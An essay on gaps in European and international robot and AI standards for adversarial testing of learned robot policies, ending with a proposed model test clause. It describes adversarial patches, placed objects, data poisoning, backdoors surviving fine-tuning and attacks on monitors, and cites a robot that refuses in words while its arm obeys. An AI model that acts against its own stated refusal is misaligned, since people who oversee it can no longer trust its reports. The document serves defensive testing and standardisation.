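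The draft may still leave the hardest choice, what counts as passing, to the maker. The heading on acceptance criteria does not show whether they include a number. One of the draft's principles lets a provider substitute another measure for a technique that is not reasonably attainable, if the provider can justify the substitution. No heading mentions movement, force or distance, so a maker could probably count a misplaced towel and a cut hand as the same kind of failure.

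CEN-CENELEC defines an adversarial example as an input with "a small perturbation" compared with a typical one. A few altered characters in an instruction fit that definition. A printed board 18 centimetres square fits it less well, and an ordinary glass placed in the arm's path hardly fits at all. The draft's wider definition of model evasion would cover the board and the glass, because it includes any attack that alters correct behaviour on particular inputs. The final text should state clearly that tests must cover large, visible objects as well as faint noise.

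A companion draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. It would help with the case of the teenager in the kitchen, because a note states that foreseeable misuse can be intentional. Another note says that the "state of the art" does not necessarily include research still at an experimental stage. A maker might cite that note to justify leaving out an attack method published a few months earlier. The German comment period for this draft runs until 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

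A separate European project, the AI trustworthiness framework, covers robustness. Its first part, on logging, is out for comment, and another part is to cover accuracy and robustness. That part could standardise the control trials a tester needs, both those without an attack and those with harmless objects.

### Red teaming and functional safety

An international guide to red teaming, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, is at an earlier stage. It will cover how to plan, carry out and report such tests on any AI system. ISO and IEC registered the project in April 2025, and it is still an approved work item, the stage before a committee draft. A shared procedure would make reports easier to compare, but guidance for every kind of AI is unlikely to specify how close a blade may come to a person. Part 8 of the same series also uses red teaming, but only for systems that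 turn text into text. A robot tester who followed it would check only the robot's reply, and could miss a failure that Zhang and colleagues found, in which a robot refuses in words while its arm carries out the command.

The European telecommunications standards body ETSI goes further on security testing. Its standard EN 304 223 requires such testing before an AI system is released and encourages independent testers, according to HackerOne's *Europe's New AI Security Standard*. HackerOne sells red-teaming services, so it has an interest in a strict reading of the standard.

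ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also called TR 5469, comes from the safety side and covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment. The kitchen robot fits the second case well. The report includes a section on malicious inputs and lists obstacles to verification that also arise in testing VLA models: no specification written in advance, limited test coverage and unpredictable behaviour. But it is a technical report, which informs engineers without binding them, and the section on malicious inputs is only about a page long.

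ISO and IEC are turning the report into a series of technical specifications, TS 22440, whose first part will contain requirements. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* records that the comment period on the third part, a collection of examples, closed in April 2026. Security is a small part of the series. In its published description, BSI, the British standards body, mentions only "general considerations" on how security threats can affect safety.

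### Protecting a machine from corruption

prEN 50742, on protecting machinery from corruption, is the draft standard most likely to affect robot makers soon. IBF Solutions' *Draft standard prEN 50742* reports that the draft had reached its final vote by early October 2026. Makers rate each safety function by the machine's exposure, the attacker's abilities and the time available, and the result determines which of four levels of protection applies. These criteria are close to an attack budget, and a maker could easily use them to describe a visitor with one hour in the kitchen.

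The protections are mostly access control, encryption and checks that nobody has altered software or messages. They would hinder a remote intruder, but not an attacker who places a printed pattern in the camera's view, because the camera records the pattern accurately and no software or message is altered.

The version sent out for comment, CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025), also contains the sentence "Vulnerabilities cannot create new hazards." That is reasonable for its two worked examples, which IBF Solutions lists as a packaging machine and a radio-controlled loading crane. An attacker can make the packaging machine's blades move at the wrong moment, but the maker already knew about the blades. If a robot can pick up almost anything, an attacker might get it to pour drain cleaner into a drinking glass, and a maker that had planned only for loading dishwashers may never have listed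 that hazard. The sentence holds for such a robot only if the risk assessment already includes every dangerous thing somebody could make it do.

Four documents from outside robotics would fill other parts of a test.

| Document | What a robot test could take from it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 62443, on the security of industrial control systems | Attacker levels from casual to well resourced, penetration testing, and rules on the independence of testers | Misleading inputs to a learned model |
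| The taxonomy of adversarial machine learning from NIST, the US standards institute | Common names for attacks, sorted by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge | Requirements, trial numbers and physical outcomes |
| ISO 21448, for road vehicles | A systematic search for conditions in which a system without any fault behaves dangerously | Deliberate attacks |
| UL 4600, for autonomous vehicles | A safety case, meaning a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe | Prescribed tests and pass thresholds |

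ISO 21448 may be the most useful of the four, even though it excludes attacks. ISO/IEC list it among the international standards that already deal with AI, and it has an annex on machine learning. A search for dangerous glare or clutter begins with the same scenes as a search for attacks. Yuhao Zhang and colleagues caused hazards with one badly placed object, exposing weaknesses that a tester following ISO 21448 might also have found while looking for accidental hazards.

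### The claim that no attack family is covered

*Zero of 36* (2026) gives the boldest estimate of the gap. Failure-First, a research project that collects attacks on robots and other physical AI systems, published the analysis itself. The project checked 36 attack families against laws and standards up to March 2026 and concluded that none was fully covered, three were partly covered and 33 had no specific coverage.

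Failure-First's count of zero covered attack families is inconsistent with its own scale. The scale counts a family as covered if a regulation explicitly requires testing or mitigation for it, and as partly covered if a general duty could apply. Failure-First objects that the EU AI Act does not name the attacks, and quotes Article 15 as requiring resilience to "attempted unauthorised alterations", which is not the Act's wording. Article 15 does name data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err, and it requires measures against them where appropriate. A visual patch is a standard example of such an input. For high-risk AI, at least patches and poisoned training data should therefore count as covered.

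The figure of 33 is also too high. The Machinery Regulation, one of the laws that Failure-First checked, contains a general duty to withstand foreseeable malicious attempts. That duty would partly cover many of the families, as would the binding workplace duties in New South Wales that the analysis itself describes. Some of the 36 families, such as harm caused by a safety mechanism, are not attacks. Failure-First also claims to cover the whole world, but its analysis is based on the EU, Australia, the United States and international standards. It leaves out China, where companies make many of the world's humanoids.

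Failure-First expected the high-risk duties to start in August 2026, but under the July 2026 law, Article 15 no longer applies directly to AI in machinery, and delegated acts have yet to replace it. Coverage for a warehouse arm is weaker now than when Failure-First made its count. The draft with an adversarial testing clause appeared after that count and may eventually improve coverage.

Failure-First's narrower claim, that the AI Act prescribes no test methods and sets no thresholds, is correct. The public text of the robot standards contains none for attacks on a learned policy either. The legal duties still apply, so "no agreed test" describes the situation better than "no regulation".

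### Why nobody has written the test

These documents show how the committees think about safety and security, but none records a committee deciding against an adversarial test for robots. Each explanation below therefore combines a documented fact with an inference.

Safety engineering developed to deal with faults. ISO/IEC recount that functional safety first addressed random hardware failures and then, as software took on a larger role, design mistakes. Feng and colleagues see TR 5469 as a decisive break with the traditional separation of safety from security, but that seems overstated because the report has only about a page on malicious inputs.

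The separation has a practical basis. Risk depends partly on the probability of harm, and CENELEC states that nobody can predict the probability that someone will exploit a vulnerability, so it is unclear how to include an attack in the risk calculation. A tester can still specify an attacker's resources and measure what that attacker achieves, without estimating how many such attackers exist.

**Security engineering focuses on preventing unauthorized access.** The protections in prEN 50742 support this explanation, and Failure-First also note that a visual patch breaches no system. The explanation has been weaker since May 2026, because the new European draft on AI cybersecurity deals with misleading inputs directly, which shows that security committees can write about attacks that need no break-in. However, the draft has to serve every industry, including readers who don't have a robot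 arm.

Probably the most important explanation is the third, that the policy counts as ordinary equipment and only the parts that protect people need strict assurance. ISO/IEC report that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and that some forbid it in safety functions. Banning neural networks from the emergency stop is sensible, but it has given the committees with the most experience of safety testing little reason to examine the network that moves the arm.

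That arrangement does not cover hazards that the safety-rated controller cannot detect, such as hot tea. EU law draws a similar line in its rules on third-party assessment. Robot committees appear to have inherited this boundary from fixed-task machines and not redrawn it for robots that accept any instruction, though the evidence for this is circumstantial.

**No laboratory has a repeatable test.** Paul Yu, an engineer who contributes to ISO's working group on service robots, writes in Intertek's *When Machines Learn* (2025) that ISO 13849 and a related standard, IEC 62061, were never meant for logic whose output can vary, and that mature tools and harmonised standards for validating such behaviour do not yet exist. Fu and colleagues measured much lower failure rates than Wang and colleagues had reported for the same kind of patch, and a committee could hardly base a pass mark on a test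 whose results vary this much between laboratories. The lack of a requirement may in turn slow work on the test, since laboratories have little commercial reason to refine a test that no standard requires.

Standards take years to complete. Genorma's *prEN 50742* lists the approval of the machinery corruption project in December 2023, almost three years before its final vote. CEN had planned to open the AI cybersecurity draft for comment by August 2025, according to its *Artificial intelligence* (2026), but opened it in May 2026. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that the first part of that framework was more than 15 months late.

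A lawsuit by ISO and IEC against the free provision of harmonised standards adds to the delay. IBF Solutions reports that it is blocking the citation of ISO and IEC standards in the Official Journal, so even a finished ISO robot standard with a good test might have to wait before it gave makers a presumption of conformity.

The ISO 13482 revision went to a vote in 2024, the year researchers first published adversarial patches against OpenVLA, so timing largely explains why it lacks a test for such attacks. But other projects have begun since then, and the headings of the newest drafts suggest that they contain no robot test either, so timing is probably not the main problem.

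### A model test clause

The clause below could go into a robot safety standard or a European standard that supports the delegated acts. As is usual in standards, "shall" marks a requirement.

1. **Scope.** This clause applies to every robot in which a learned policy chooses movements, whether or not the policy performs a safety function. Where a safety function prevents a hazardous outcome, the maker may test that function instead, by sending it dangerous commands with the policy disconnected.
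2. **Threat model.** The maker shall consider an authorised user, a bystander, a supplier and a remote intruder. It shall state what each can reach, what each knows and wants, and the budget of each. It shall give reasons for excluding any of them.
3. **Attack families.** The tester shall search for attacks through instructions, through objects and printed patterns, through altered sensor data, and through the model and its training data. Where the robot has a software monitor, the tester shall attack it together with the policy. The tester shall also try to provoke needless stops. Each search shall produce new attacks, using methods published up to six months before testing begins.
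4. **Outcomes.** Before the first trial, the maker shall list the physical states that count as hazardous and set a measurable threshold for each. The list shall include dangers that appear after the robot has stopped. A refusal in words shall not count as a safe outcome, and a failed task shall not count as a hazardous one.
5. **Minimum trials.** The tester shall complete at least 30 independent searches per attack family and run each resulting attack ten times on the complete robot. The tester shall also run at least 300 trials without an attack and 300 with harmless controls. The robot passes if no trial ends in a hazardous outcome. If an outcome could kill or permanently injure someone, the maker shall remove the hazard by design or complete 300 searches per family. For hidden triggers, the report shall list what the tester tried and claim no upper limit on the risk.
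6. **Reporting.** The report shall identify the tested weights, software and safety settings. It shall give the budget used, the count and confidence interval for each outcome, all aborted trials, and the robot's normal task success. It shall also state how quickly the robot recovered after each attack and how far simulated results differed from real ones.
7. **Retesting.** The maker shall repeat the searches after any change to the weights, sensors, gripper, motion software, safety settings or permitted tasks, and at least once a year while it sells the robot. After a change that cannot affect movement, it may rerun the earlier attacks instead.
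8. **Independence.** The people who choose the attacks and judge the outcomes shall not have trained the policy or be responsible for the release date. They shall have access to the weights. If the robot works near children or people who cannot easily move away, an outside organisation shall carry out the test.

The most important change from current practice is the requirement's scope, which depends on what the robot can do to people, not on whether the policy has a protective purpose. This scope also gives makers a cheaper way to comply where ordinary safety functions are enough. For example, a maker that puts lids on the cups and keeps knives in a locked drawer has fewer outcomes to test.

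The minimum of 30 searches is a compromise. It leaves open the possibility that nearly one attacker in ten would succeed, which many people would find too weak a limit for a robot in a home. A higher minimum would be safer but might be more than small companies could manage. The choice is not a scientific one, which is a good reason for a committee to make it openly instead of each maker deciding in private, as happens now.

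Two of the reporting items, recovery time and the loss between simulation and reality, come from Liu and colleagues' list of measures that evaluations need. Failure-First compared 100 pairs of models and found a significant loss of safety after modification in 25, which supports the retest rule. Those comparisons are no better reviewed than the count of 36 families, but they agree with the experiments in which backdoors survived fine-tuning.

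Retesting would be the most expensive part of the requirement. The kitchen robot's campaign took about 300 hours of trials, so a maker that releases new weights every month would need several robots under test almost constantly. It would probably release updates less often, which could delay the repair of a dangerous fault. A committee might therefore allow an urgent repair to go out after a shorter test, with the full test to follow.

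### Whether the test would age

A fixed list of attacks goes out of date, and makers can train a policy to pass it. A policy trained on last year's attack patterns may ignore those and still follow a new one.

The clause therefore specifies the procedure but not the individual attacks. A maker can train against printed patterns in general, which is welcome, but not against a particular pattern that the tester has yet to make. The tester should also keep the room layouts secret until the trials begin.

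Failure-First proposes reviewing the test method every two or three years. That is often enough for the procedure but too slow for the attacks. Between 2024 and 2026, adversarial patches went from requiring a model's full weights to disrupting unseen models. Tying the attack searches to recently published methods avoids waiting for a new edition of the standard. This may create a legal difficulty, because the Commission cites a particular edition and manufacturers will want to know in advance what it requires. The six-month cut-off is meant to give them a fixed date.

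A more serious weakness of open-ended searches is that two laboratories may get different results. A skilled team could find failures in a robot that a careless team had passed, so makers would have a reason to hire the careless team. Standards bodies could reduce this problem by having each laboratory attack a reference policy, the public version of OpenVLA on a standard arm, before testing a product. If a laboratory's searches found no failures where other laboratories find them easily, its clean result for the kitchen robot would not count. OpenVLA's weights are already public, so laboratories could start comparing their results before any committee agrees on a threshold.
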